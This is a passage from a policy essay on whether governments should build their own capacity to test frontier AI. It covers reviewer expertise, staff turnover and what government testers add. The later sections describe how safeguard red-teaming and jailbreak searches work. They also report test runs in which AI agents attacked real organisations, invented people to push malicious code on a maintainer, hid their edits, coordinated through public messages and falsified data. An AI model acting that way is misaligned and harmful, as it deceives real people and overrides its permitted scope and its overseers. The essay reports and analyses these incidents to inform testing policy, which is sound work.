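By contrast, a researcher at the Canadian laboratory realised that another laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then considered insignificant. He said he could see this only because of his previous experience. In Collins's study, this is about the most direct example of practice helping someone judge another person's work, though it is one man's recollection. *Collins*, an online summary of the sociologist's work, quotes a related finding from his 1985 book *Changing Order* that nobody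 managed to build the laser when their only informant was a "middle man".

Inexperience can also make a reviewer too strict. The laboratory that struggled with its electrodes was trying to meet a standard of precision that didn't matter. An official who has learned about evaluations only from documents might reject a good report over a trivial setting and accept a poor one because it has all the right headings.

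The claim is easier to assess if it specifies a minimum amount of practice. A reasonable version is that anyone who checks reports on a certain kind of test should have carried out at least a few such tests, from the first prompt to the written conclusion, though not necessarily on the model in the report. Staff could practise without any developer's permission by running published tests on models that anyone can download. They would learn less this way about unreleased models and versions without safeguards, but they would encounter refusals, bugs, cheating and the temptation to stop early.

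This would cost much less than a state laboratory. If six reviewers each spent six weeks a year running tests, the government would pay for 36 weeks of work, less than one full-time post, plus computing. So even if reviewers need experience running tests to check them, that alone wouldn't justify having the government re-run each developer's tests, let alone design its own.

### Judges, checklists and machines

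People in other fields assess work they don't perform. Judges decide medical negligence cases without having operated on anyone, auditors approve the accounts of businesses they couldn't run, and drug reviewers assess trials that companies conducted. If they can do this competently, a well-trained official should be able to judge an AI evaluation.

Judges and auditors have help that a reader of AI test reports usually lacks. A judge hears experts from both sides, who are paid to find flaws in each other's evidence. An auditor works from accounting standards that took decades to develop, and checks some things directly, such as by counting the stock in a warehouse. AI testing has few settled standards, and normally no opposing expert reviews a developer's report. A government could hire an outside tester to criticise each report, but it would then have to judge between the tester and the developer.

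The auditor's example does suggest a cheaper way to practice. A reviewer with a developer's full logs could learn to find refusals, bugs and cheating in them without running a model. Kirgis and colleagues did much the same with τ-Bench when they reviewed the records of 13 models. Logs are less useful for learning when to stop, because they contain only what the developer tried.

Collins himself later made one of the better arguments against the need for practice. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), he and Robert Evans argued that people who spend long enough among specialists can develop "interactional expertise", the ability to discuss a field competently without being able to do the work. A regulator might develop it by placing officials alongside testers at AISI or a private evaluator for a few months. But the officials would still be learning from people who run tests, so someone has to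 keep running them.

The large amount of written guidance now available can also replace some experience. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government testing institutes suggest keeping tuning and scoring separate by using two to five questions for first experiments, roughly 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. They also tell testers to compare their early results with published ones, because a provider may be running a degraded version of the model without anyone noticing.

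An official who had never run a test could turn these instructions into questions for a developer, such as whether the team looked at the final test questions while it was still adjusting its prompts, or how many of the AI grader's marks a person checked. The Network considers adjusting prompts after seeing the final questions among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation, so a checklist that helped officials catch it would be valuable. But a developer can truthfully answer that it read a sample of transcripts, and the official would still have to judge whether it read the right ones.

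The Network's guidance doesn't cover how to build evaluations, interpret their results or test safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of the special problems of testing agents. Someone may still be able to write such guidance, and the Network says it may cover some of these areas later. For now, its guidance is most complete for automated question-and-answer tests, where an inexperienced reviewer probably needs the least help. Dubois and colleagues, who do cover agents, observe that much of what people know about analysing logs remains in blog posts and internal reports.

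AISI has tried to write more of this down in its *Engineering Playbook*, a public guide to the systems behind its evaluations. It describes much of the work as "invisible, rarely documented" and says that every serious team has had to develop it from scratch. The guide's five parts cover testing software, safe containment, connections to model providers, the researchers' working platform and large-scale computing. Some of this knowledge probably seemed tacit only because nobody had had time to write it down. But a new institute could build everything in the guide without getting any better at working out why a model had failed.

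AISI's own requests to developers suggest that practice and documents together aren't enough. It wants regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff most experienced in evaluating the model, so that it can learn which elicitation techniques work and compare its results with the company's. These discussions would be rather like the laser builders' telephone calls, and the need for them means that even skilled government testers may depend on the developers they are supposed to check.

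Automation might make much of the craft unnecessary. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave AI reviewers a list of known ways to cheat on each test, with examples and an "other" category for anything not listed. People then checked each case of successful cheating that the AI reviewers reported. Kirgis and colleagues defend this division of labour by arguing that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still review transcripts competently.

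However, Dubois and colleagues found that the automatic readers sometimes began doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and sometimes reported content that wasn't there. They advise reading transcripts by hand before building such a tool, then testing it against human judgements and retesting it whenever the underlying model changes. Better models will presumably make fewer of these mistakes, and the checking may not always need as many people as it does now. But an official who receives only the tool's count of cheating attempts must take that number on trust too.

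The evidence here doesn't show whether people who have run evaluations are better at judging reports. Collins studied people trying to build a laser or repeat a measurement. Kirgis and colleagues show that careful reading of logs can greatly change a score, and Dubois and colleagues explain how to do that reading, but neither group compared reviewers who had run evaluations with reviewers who hadn't. The claim that running evaluations makes people better at judging reports therefore rests on analogy and on the experience of testers, who have some interest in believing their skills are indispensable.

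An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether people need experience running evaluations to spot weak ones. AISI, for example, could take twenty of its past evaluations, write up half as they stood after two days of elicitation and the rest as they stood at the end, and remove any mention of the time spent. It could then ask experienced testers, and statisticians given the Network's guidance, to identify the two-day versions. If the statisticians did as well as the testers, a government could reasonably rely on readers with a good checklist.

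Without a result of that kind, the claim seems likely to be right for tests of agents, where much depends on what happens during the test, but doubtful for multiple-choice tests with a published method. A government can act on the claim without being certain of it, because the minimum amount of practice would cost about as much as one more member of staff.

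## How fast does government staff's knowledge go out of date?

A reviewer who runs tests for six weeks a year spends the other 46 relying on what they learned. If models and methods change quickly, that knowledge may be wrong by the time a developer's report arrives. From this, supporters of government testing conclude that officials must test continuously, while sceptics conclude that officials will always be behind and should leave the work to others.

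### From early 2024 to late 2026

A tester hired by a government in January 2024 would probably soon have had reason to replace the testing software they had just learned, because AISI released its Inspect testing software that May. In September, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and testers had to start deciding how much reasoning to allow. By 2026, that choice could more than triple GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of puzzles.

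By April 2026 the best model could solve most of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could solve until a year earlier. Testers who knew how to coax a weak model through short challenges now had to learn to build whole simulated networks. By the summer of 2026 they also had to watch for models that exploited the scoring or got out of the test environment. Even SWE-bench Verified stayed in favour for only 18 months, which is shorter than a two-year government contract.

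Defences changed too. Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) covers almost exactly this period. Irving joined AISI from Google DeepMind in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. AI control research looks for ways to limit the damage a model could do even if it were working against its users. When AISI began this research, no developer had such protections in place, so researchers had to simulate defences and then attack them. By the time Irving wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had both deployed monitors for this purpose, so there were real defences to study.

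Testers also make some of their own knowledge obsolete. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes an AISI team that broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team reports such weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them. If the fix works, the trick becomes useless, though the testers still have a better sense of where to look next.

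Other knowledge barely aged. The formula for the standard error of a difference between two scores was the same in 2026 as in 2024. Good testers still kept tuning tasks separate from scoring tasks. They also still began by writing out a path to harm, although the paths changed once models had broken into real companies. Laws also change, but usually with a published text and plenty of notice. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the power to fine developers of general-purpose models followed two years later.

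### What job adverts show

*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) measures how quickly technical jobs change, using 22.7 million online job adverts from 2007 and 2019. A data firm had sorted the adverts' requirements into about 15,000 skills. The economists counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and either hadn't existed in 2007 or had become 20 times as common. They compared adverts from the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, so that changes in who advertises online wouldn't distort the results.

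By 2019, 47% of computing and mathematical jobs required at least one new skill, compared with less than 20% in education and law. About 41% of computing and engineering adverts required a new skill, whether they were for beginners or for people with 12 or more years of experience.

Deming and Noray also built an index of change for each occupation by adding up how much the frequency of each skill had risen or fallen. The average was 3.0. Computing occupations scored 4.8, mathematical ones 3.5 and schoolteachers 1.6. This partly supports the idea that knowledge of statistics lasts longer than knowledge of software, though mathematical jobs also changed faster than average. By degree subject, mathematics and statistics scored 2.85, slightly below the average, and computer science scored 4.06. But a degree's score is an average over the jobs its young graduates take, so the mathematics score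 partly reflects where those graduates work.

Pay follows the same pattern. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than a comparison group of other graduates early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. The decline came from the jobs and not the degrees. People with other degrees who worked in these technical fields started with a premium near 40%, which halved within a decade, while computing and engineering graduates who worked elsewhere pulled further ahead. Deming and Noray explain this with a model in which a worker's productivity after *n* years is proportional to

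(*H* + *na*)(1 − Δ)*ⁿ*,

where *H* is what the worker learned in education, *a* is what the worker learns on the job each year, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. A high Δ eats up the gains from experience. They accept that other things, such as differences in promotion prospects, probably explain part of the pay pattern.

None of this comes close to showing that an AI tester's knowledge halves in a year or two. Only about 16% of the computing and mathematical adverts from 2007 listed a skill that had become obsolete by 2019. If skills had a half-life of 18 months, less than half a percent of the skills listed in 2007 would have remained by then. But adverts are a coarse measure. "Machine learning" counts as the same skill in 2007 and 2019, although people who do it had to learn a great deal in between. The data also stop in 2019 and cover whole occupations. They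 are good evidence that technical knowledge ages faster than most, but they don't show how fast it ages for people who test frontier models.

### A team that stops testing

An example with assumed numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose the fast-ageing part of a team's knowledge loses half its value every 18 months, a quarter of the staff leave each year, and nobody replaces them. Both numbers are guesses. If the team stops testing, it stops learning, so *a* in Deming and Noray's formula is zero. After *n* years, with a share *r* leaving each year, the team keeps

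(½)^(*n*/1.5) × (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*

of its fast-ageing knowledge. After one year that is 0.63 × 0.75, or about 47%, and after two years it is 22%. The table gives the share left after one year under other assumptions.

| Half-life of the knowledge | 10% of staff leave | 25% leave | 40% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 45% | 38% | 30% |
| 18 months | 57% | 47% | 38% |
| 36 months | 71% | 60% | 48% |

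In the middle case, the team loses more of its knowledge to ageing than to departures. It would keep 63% if nobody left and 75% if nothing went out of date.

Whether a team loses more knowledge to ageing or to departures depends on how much of its knowledge lasts. Suppose half of what the team knows is statistics, experimental design and law, which doesn't age but leaves with the people who know it. Stopping all departures would then preserve 81% of the team's total knowledge, while stopping ageing would preserve only 75%. At the same rates of ageing and departure, ageing is the bigger problem only if more than about two-thirds of the team's knowledge goes out of date quickly. A manager who believes the work is mostly about the latest elicitation techniques should therefore spend money on constant testing, and one who believes it is mostly about sound method should spend it on keeping people.

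If a fully up-to-date recruit replaces each person who leaves, the idle team ends the year with 72% of its fast-ageing knowledge, more than if nobody had left. So some turnover can be useful, provided the government can hire people whose knowledge is current.

### How AISI keeps up

AISI keeps its staff's knowledge current mainly by continuing to test models. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), reports in its annual accounts that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, or about one a month since its founding. AISI released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times. Staff also do their own research. According to its *Careers* page, AISI offers them freedom to pursue "research bets without product pressure", five days a year for learning, and money for training and conferences.

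Hiring was harder to fix, because the British civil service normally has to fill posts through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says that the people AISI wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission regulates civil service recruitment and can legally make exceptions. After AISI approached it in 2024, it began a pilot that gave the institute "Class Approvals". These let AISI appoint a small number of people to certain kinds of role without open competition, as long as it put them through technical and behavioural interviews and reported what it had done. The Commission later expanded the pilot and extended the approach to other organisations. It gives no figure for how quickly AISI now hires.

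These appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* lists fixed terms of more than two years among the cases that need the Commission's specific approval. Its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes AISI's head of testing, on a 24-month appointment. An AISI advert from May 2024 offered 12 to 24 months and allowed loans or secondments, in which people work for the institute temporarily before returning to their usual employer. DSIT's *Response* to questions about appointments made without competition describes "significant numbers" of secondees and fixed-term technical staff across the department, with many of the recent ones at AISI.

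Two-year terms are usually too short for staff recruited from abroad to get security clearance. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, but the usual clearance for secret material requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. A researcher who arrived from San Francisco on a 24-month contract would typically become eligible about when the contract ended. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, made a related complaint in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* and also blamed rigid promotion rules for frustrating staff.

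To compete on pay, AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the normal civil service salary. Its spring 2026 advert for a *Cyber Security Researcher* offers £85,000 to £95,000 at the lowest of three levels, of which only £42,495 is base salary, and £125,000 to £135,000 at the highest. With the allowance, even the lowest level pays more than the £81,000 starting salary of AISI's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, who oversees hiring, finance and security for an organisation of about 250 people. The 2024 advert had the same overall range and the same base salaries at the two lower levels, so inflation has since cut the value of the offer. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with attracting top technical people although the private sector pays more.

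Official accounts give more detail on how AISI recruits people than on how long they stay. Turnover is easiest to see among its leaders. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as head, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the institute's directors. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had become vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and the careers page lists a former chief scientist and a former research director. Leadership changes can disrupt an institute's plans, but they don't show whether a tenth or a quarter of its testers leave each year.

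### Brussels without the special arrangements

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than AISI and has found it harder to hire. Press reports differ slightly on the size of the unit that oversees the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 people, while tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, gives 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes an additional 38 people who will monitor AI companies, which may be much the same team. According to *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, the job will probably take more than 150 people, and recruitment has been slow largely because of the EU's rigid pay scales.

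The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while it drew up the code of practice that developers now follow. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a background in telecoms policy. According to tportal, he has no direct experience in AI safety. The head of a regulator mostly needs knowledge that goes out of date slowly, so this matters less than it may seem, but it makes the unit more dependent on the technical staff it has struggled to recruit.

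Pay probably explains part of the difference between London and Brussels, but the two bodies differ in too many other ways to tell how much. AISI started earlier, can offer researchers more freedom and doesn't have to enforce anything. Still, AISI shows that a government can hire such people if it is willing to change its rules.

### Keep testing or give up?

The sceptics are right that a government won't match the laboratories in every area. Wallich, who wants more public capacity, thinks the gap between AI capability and oversight is still widening. Irving accepts that some research is easiest to do inside an AI company, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the newest models. He once believed that most worthwhile safety research belonged there, but now thinks that was a mistake because companies tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies. An outside team can know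 less than the developer overall and still think of a test that the developer has missed.

Private evaluators' knowledge goes out of date as fast as civil servants' does, so the sceptics' argument also depends on outsiders being able to update their knowledge more easily. They may well be able to, since they can usually pay more and hire without a commission's approval. A government that relied on them would need fewer officials with up-to-date knowledge, but it would still need some to judge the outsiders' work.

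The supporters' conclusion also goes further than their premise. If knowledge goes out of date, that is a reason for whoever checks the tests to practise often, which can cost much less than testing every model. Suppose a block of practice brings a reviewer fully up to date and the half-life is 18 months. Just before the next block, a reviewer who practises once a year has 63% of that knowledge left, compared with 79% for one who practises every six months and 89% for one who practises every three months. Splitting six weeks of practice a year into four blocks keeps reviewers much more current at little extra cost, as long as each block is long enough to teach them something.

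Outdated knowledge is a bigger problem for re-running tests than for some of the work of designing them. Re-running a test well requires current knowledge of harnesses, settings and elicitation. Deciding which risks to test for, and how much evidence would be enough, depends more on threat modelling and statistics, which change more slowly. A government could keep permanent staff for these decisions and rely on short-term recruits or contractors for the newest techniques, though each group would need to understand the other's work well enough to notice mistakes in it.

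Constant testing can also strain staff. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that several AISI employees had gone on sick leave because of stress, and that tight schedules for testing unreleased models had contributed to low morale. If the pace drives people out, the team's knowledge ages more slowly, but the team loses more of the people who hold it. By the earlier arithmetic, a team in which half of all knowledge is durable could easily lose more knowledge through departures than it saves by staying current.

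Staff also need access to new models to stay current. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House asked American laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access returned after 17 days. If fast-ageing knowledge has an 18-month half-life, a team loses only about 2% of it in 17 days without testing, but would lose over a third in a year, even if no one left.

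### Testers who go back

Recruits from the laboratories bring the most current knowledge, but they are also the people the laboratories most want to hire back, and short contracts make their return more likely. If every tester left after two years, half the team would go each year. If their replacements were fully up to date, even an idle team would still have 81% of its fast-ageing knowledge after a year. But it would have lost half of the people who knew how its tests worked, why it had abandoned earlier ones, and what the rest of government needed from the results.

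Irving left AISI to start a non-profit research organisation, and Wallich left to join an existing one. Two people are too few to show where most staff go after leaving.

Testers who hope to work for an AI developer have a reason not to offend it, which can lead to regulatory capture. Even honest testers who leave for a developer take with them knowledge of the government's private tests and their weaknesses. A waiting period before former testers can join a developer would help with both problems, and it is more effective because their knowledge goes out of date. A set of tests that stays useful for 14 months would be close to retirement after a one-year wait.

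But the rule would also harm testers. With the assumed half-life, a researcher who spent a year away from frontier models would lose more than a third of the fast-ageing knowledge that laboratories pay for, and people who foresaw this might never join the government. A former tester could spend the year at a university or a private evaluator, or the government could pay them while they wait, which would cost between £85,000 and £135,000 per person at AISI's advertised rates.

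## What can government testers do that others cannot?

Supporters of government testing point to five advantages over private evaluators. Officials can use secret intelligence about weapons and hacking, they have the authority to handle dangerous results, developers give them models with safeguards reduced or removed, they can compare all developers on one scale, and they can warn other agencies. Some of these advantages depend on a company's goodwill, which private evaluators can also earn.

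GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case because OpenAI let both a government institute and several private organisations examine it before its release in September 2026.

### How a safeguard test works

Developers protect a model in layers. They train it to refuse some requests, run classifiers that scan conversations and block harmful answers, and restrict or ban suspicious accounts. A safeguard test measures how hard these layers are to get past and how much an attacker gains by doing so.

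The testers first run the model without its safeguards to find out what harm it could help someone do. If it can't help anyone attack a power station, it matters little whether the safeguards would have stopped it. They then switch the safeguards on and make plain requests, some harmful and some harmless, because safeguards that block harmless work also do damage. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with both kinds of request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

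Skilled red-teamers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) try to make a system's safeguards fail. They most want to find a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that works on many forbidden requests without a new design for each, and AISI tracks how long they need to find one. The British government's summary of the institute's findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes safeguards as improving, although every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

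A bypass may also make the model less capable, so testers have to measure what the model can still do. When OpenAI grades a jailbreak, it first checks how many forbidden requests the jailbreak works on and then how much worse the model has become at the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 60% of a set of harmful tasks without protections and 2% with them. After 40 hours the testers find a bypass, and the model completes 45%. The safeguards would then delay a skilled attacker by 40 hours and leave them with a model that completes a quarter fewer of the tasks than it would without protections.

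Finally, the testers send the developer enough detail to reproduce the failure, the developer fixes it, and the testers try again. They need to try more than the original attack, because the fix may block only that version. Before Astra's release, OpenAI re-ran known attacks, tried variations on them and searched for new ones. The known attacks and the variations produced no successful exploits on its hacking benchmark, but the search found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then had to counter.

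If testers find nothing, the result means little unless readers know how much effort the testers made. Suppose a team finds bypasses at a steady rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it finds none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to about 5% when *r* = 3/*T*. A team that finds nothing in 300 hours can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one per 100 hours. But at a rate of one per 100 hours, an attacker who spent 100 hours would have a 63% chance of finding a bypass. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's account of their work doesn't include their hours, so outsiders can't make this calculation.

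### Who gets the unprotected model?

AISI's *Incident Report* on its July 2026 tests explains that the institute can switch off developers' filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". The American testing centre often receives models on similar terms. OpenAI's system card shows that private testers had comparable access to Astra, although supporters sometimes treat such access as exclusive to government.

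| Who tested Astra | Access or set-up | One finding |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (government) | Pre-release model, including its private reasoning | Attacked targets outside the permitted scope in some simulated hacking tests |
| SecureBio (non-profit) | Pre-release versions, one without biological safeguards | Highest score SecureBio had seen on its virology test |
| Irregular (security company) | Three sets of hacking tests, without public internet access | Solved 86 of 226 challenges on real products, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
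| Apollo Research (private evaluator) | Near-final version for three days, with private reasoning visible for two | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task |
| Four red-teaming companies | Protected model, with feedback on which safeguard had blocked them | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* thanks OpenAI for a commitment to testing that let Irregular evaluate the model in depth. OpenAI had promised before the release to let "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" test the model, and its promise treated both groups the same. Testers of open-weight models don't need anyone's consent, since they can download the weights and try to remove the safeguards themselves.

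Government testers' advantage comes mostly from company cooperation. A developer may trust a government with a model version that it wouldn't give to a small firm. A government can also pass a law that requires access, though access in Britain and the United States still depends on agreements. Astra suggests that, for at least one large developer, whether a tester is a government makes little difference to what it can see.

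### AISI's runs of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents at AISI, a government laboratory, attacked real people and organisations. AISI was comparing an old simulated company network with a new one, and ran seven models on the two networks 122 times in total. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI had turned off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

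In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

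In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thinks that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

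Anthropic and OpenAI had already published accounts of their own incidents, in which their models attacked real systems during tests. AISI also found sustained deception of real people. Scientific American reports that the institute considered the Mythos episode its clearest example of a model doing this without being specifically told to deceive. AISI also tested both companies' models in the same set-up, which neither company had reported doing. The institute can't yet tell how far the agents believed the people they were writing to were fictional.

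Being part of the state had little to do with the discovery. AISI wasn't testing for this behaviour, but its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Anthropic was much slower, and its evidence had sat in its logs for up to three months, but AISI had the advantage that the agent used something as conspicuous as Tor.

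AISI also helped cause the incident. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. But agents also went beyond what was permitted in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second independent tester disclosed similar incidents on the same day as AISI.

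### What AISI added on GPT-6 Astra

AISI used what it had learned in July to build a new test and ran it on Astra before release. The result is the best public example of a government test that changes how we interpret a developer's own results.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In one of the tests behind this claim, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a second, forbidden target in the surrounding system. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra did so in none.

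AISI put Astra in a simulated hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the network and websites, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%, plus or minus about three percentage points). Its actions included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

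A misunderstanding of the rules doesn't fully explain Astra's behaviour. In a subset of runs that AISI considered more likely to produce this behaviour, Astra's reasoning addressed the scope of the task every time. Astra often requested permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, even when its private reasoning identified them as automated.

On 28 September AISI added that, in its simulations, Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, although OpenAI's general summary had described Astra as better at staying within scope. Both findings can be true, because a model can learn to leave a planted target alone and still misuse an internet connection. But an official who had only OpenAI's own tests would have had no reason to suspect this misuse, and no way to know how much a clearer instruction reduces it.

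The result has a serious weakness, which AISI acknowledges. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has worked out that the target is fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real one. AISI was still studying this when the system card came out. AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research without being prompted to, and found no instances. That result is reassuring, and it is more useful to OpenAI because an outside tester produced it.

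AISI thought of this simulation because of its own accident in July, and OpenAI's testers apparently hadn't thought of it. A private evaluator with the same experience could have built the same simulation. OpenAI also published AISI's main numbers in its own system card on the day of release. The case is good evidence for letting several outside teams test a model, and it shows that a government team can be useful.

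### One scale for every developer

OpenAI's system card mostly compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier models. These comparisons show whether the company is making progress, but not whether its model is more dangerous than a rival's. An outside tester can run everyone's models on the same tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's figures for four models on its expert-level hacking tasks.

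| Model | Developer | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

The whole suite has only 95 tasks across four difficulty levels, so the 2.8-point gap between the first two models is too small to rank them. The gap of about 16 points between those two and the rest is more informative. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview on its expert-level tasks, presumably with different tasks or settings, so it is safest to compare scores within a single table, even when they all come from one institute.

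Government testers have a clearer advantage in comparing safeguards than in comparing capabilities, because private organisations such as ARC Prize, Epoch AI and METR also compare different developers' models on common tests. The British government's summary of AISI's findings reports that safeguards protect some companies' models better than others. A developer would struggle to establish this alone, because its rivals have little reason to show it how their safeguards work or let it attack them.

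Comparing models also requires equal access to each one, which testers don't always get. Apollo Research compared how often Astra and GPT-5.5 showed awareness of being tested, but it had to leave out Sol, the model in between, because it hadn't been able to see Sol's private reasoning. All three models came from one company. A tester comparing safeguards across the industry needs similar access from every developer at about the same time. A government is in a good position to get this, because companies find it harder to refuse and needn't worry that it will sell what it learns to a competitor. But a private evaluator that all the developers trusted could do the same job.

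### What secrets add

The argument from secret knowledge is harder to judge, because outsiders can't see most of the evidence. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow it to test in classified environments. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce gives the centre regular feedback. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's members as experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

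Government experts could improve a test in ways that a developer can't. An intelligence analyst may know which step stopped a real group from making a weapon, and so which kind of help from a model would matter most. Such knowledge would also help in setting thresholds. OpenAI used three new biology tests to judge whether Astra could help an expert create a new pathogen, and it had to decide what score would be alarming. It describes this as difficult, and relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Officials who had studied actual weapons programmes could presumably set better thresholds, at least for the kinds of weapon those programmes tried to build.

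It is much less clear what the 40 evaluations have added in practice. NIST's announcement contains no results. When the centre tests an unreleased model, it gives the government information that the developer hasn't published, but outsiders can't tell whether the centre found anything the developer didn't already know. The published results don't settle the matter. In a 2024 test, the centre got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards with publicly available methods. In a joint assessment with AISI, it found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. Both checks were useful, but a good private team could probably have done either. The 40 evaluations show that the centre is busy and that developers cooperate with it, but they don't show that secrets made the tests better.

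Governments can also share secret knowledge with people who aren't civil servants. The American government owns its nuclear weapons laboratories, but contractors run them, and the contractors' employees handle some of the country's most sensitive information. A government could give a private evaluator's staff security clearances in the same way. Developers have their own experts and can consult others, as OpenAI did when it gathered 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists for a two-day workshop on biological threats.

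A contractor can use secret intelligence in a test only if the government shares it. Officials have to choose which intelligence should shape the test and who may see it, and someone with the right clearance has to decide what the result means for national security. If a government hands over those decisions too, it can't tell whether the contractor has tested for the right threat. Secret knowledge is therefore a strong reason for government staff to help design tests for the gravest threats and judge the results, but a much weaker reason for them to run the software.

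### Dangerous results and warnings

Sometimes the result of a test is dangerous. If a model produces a working attack or a plausible recipe for a weapon, the testers need to store it safely and find out whether it would work.

Private testers already find and report dangerous software flaws. Irregular's tests of Astra uncovered previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let a user who hadn't logged in read and change data in a widely used database system. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the organisations responsible, which is normal practice in computer security. AISI's July runs show that a government laboratory isn't automatically a safer place for dangerous work.

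Only the government, or a contractor it has cleared, can ask a model for a nuclear weapon design and have an expert check the answer. Under American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons generally counts as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. Similar limits can apply in biology or hacking when checking an answer would require secret information. They don't apply to ordinary software vulnerabilities, which evaluators can check without such information.

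Government testers who already work with a defence department can describe to it in full a weakness that only people with clearance may know about, and can learn in return whether what the model proposed would work. This is harder for a private evaluator, which may also have promised the developer confidentiality, as METR did with OpenAI. A government can accept similar terms, so its agreements need to state which agencies its testers may inform without asking the developer. Any tester can warn the victims of an attack. AISI told GitHub and other affected parties what its agents had done before it published its report, and a private evaluator could have done the same.

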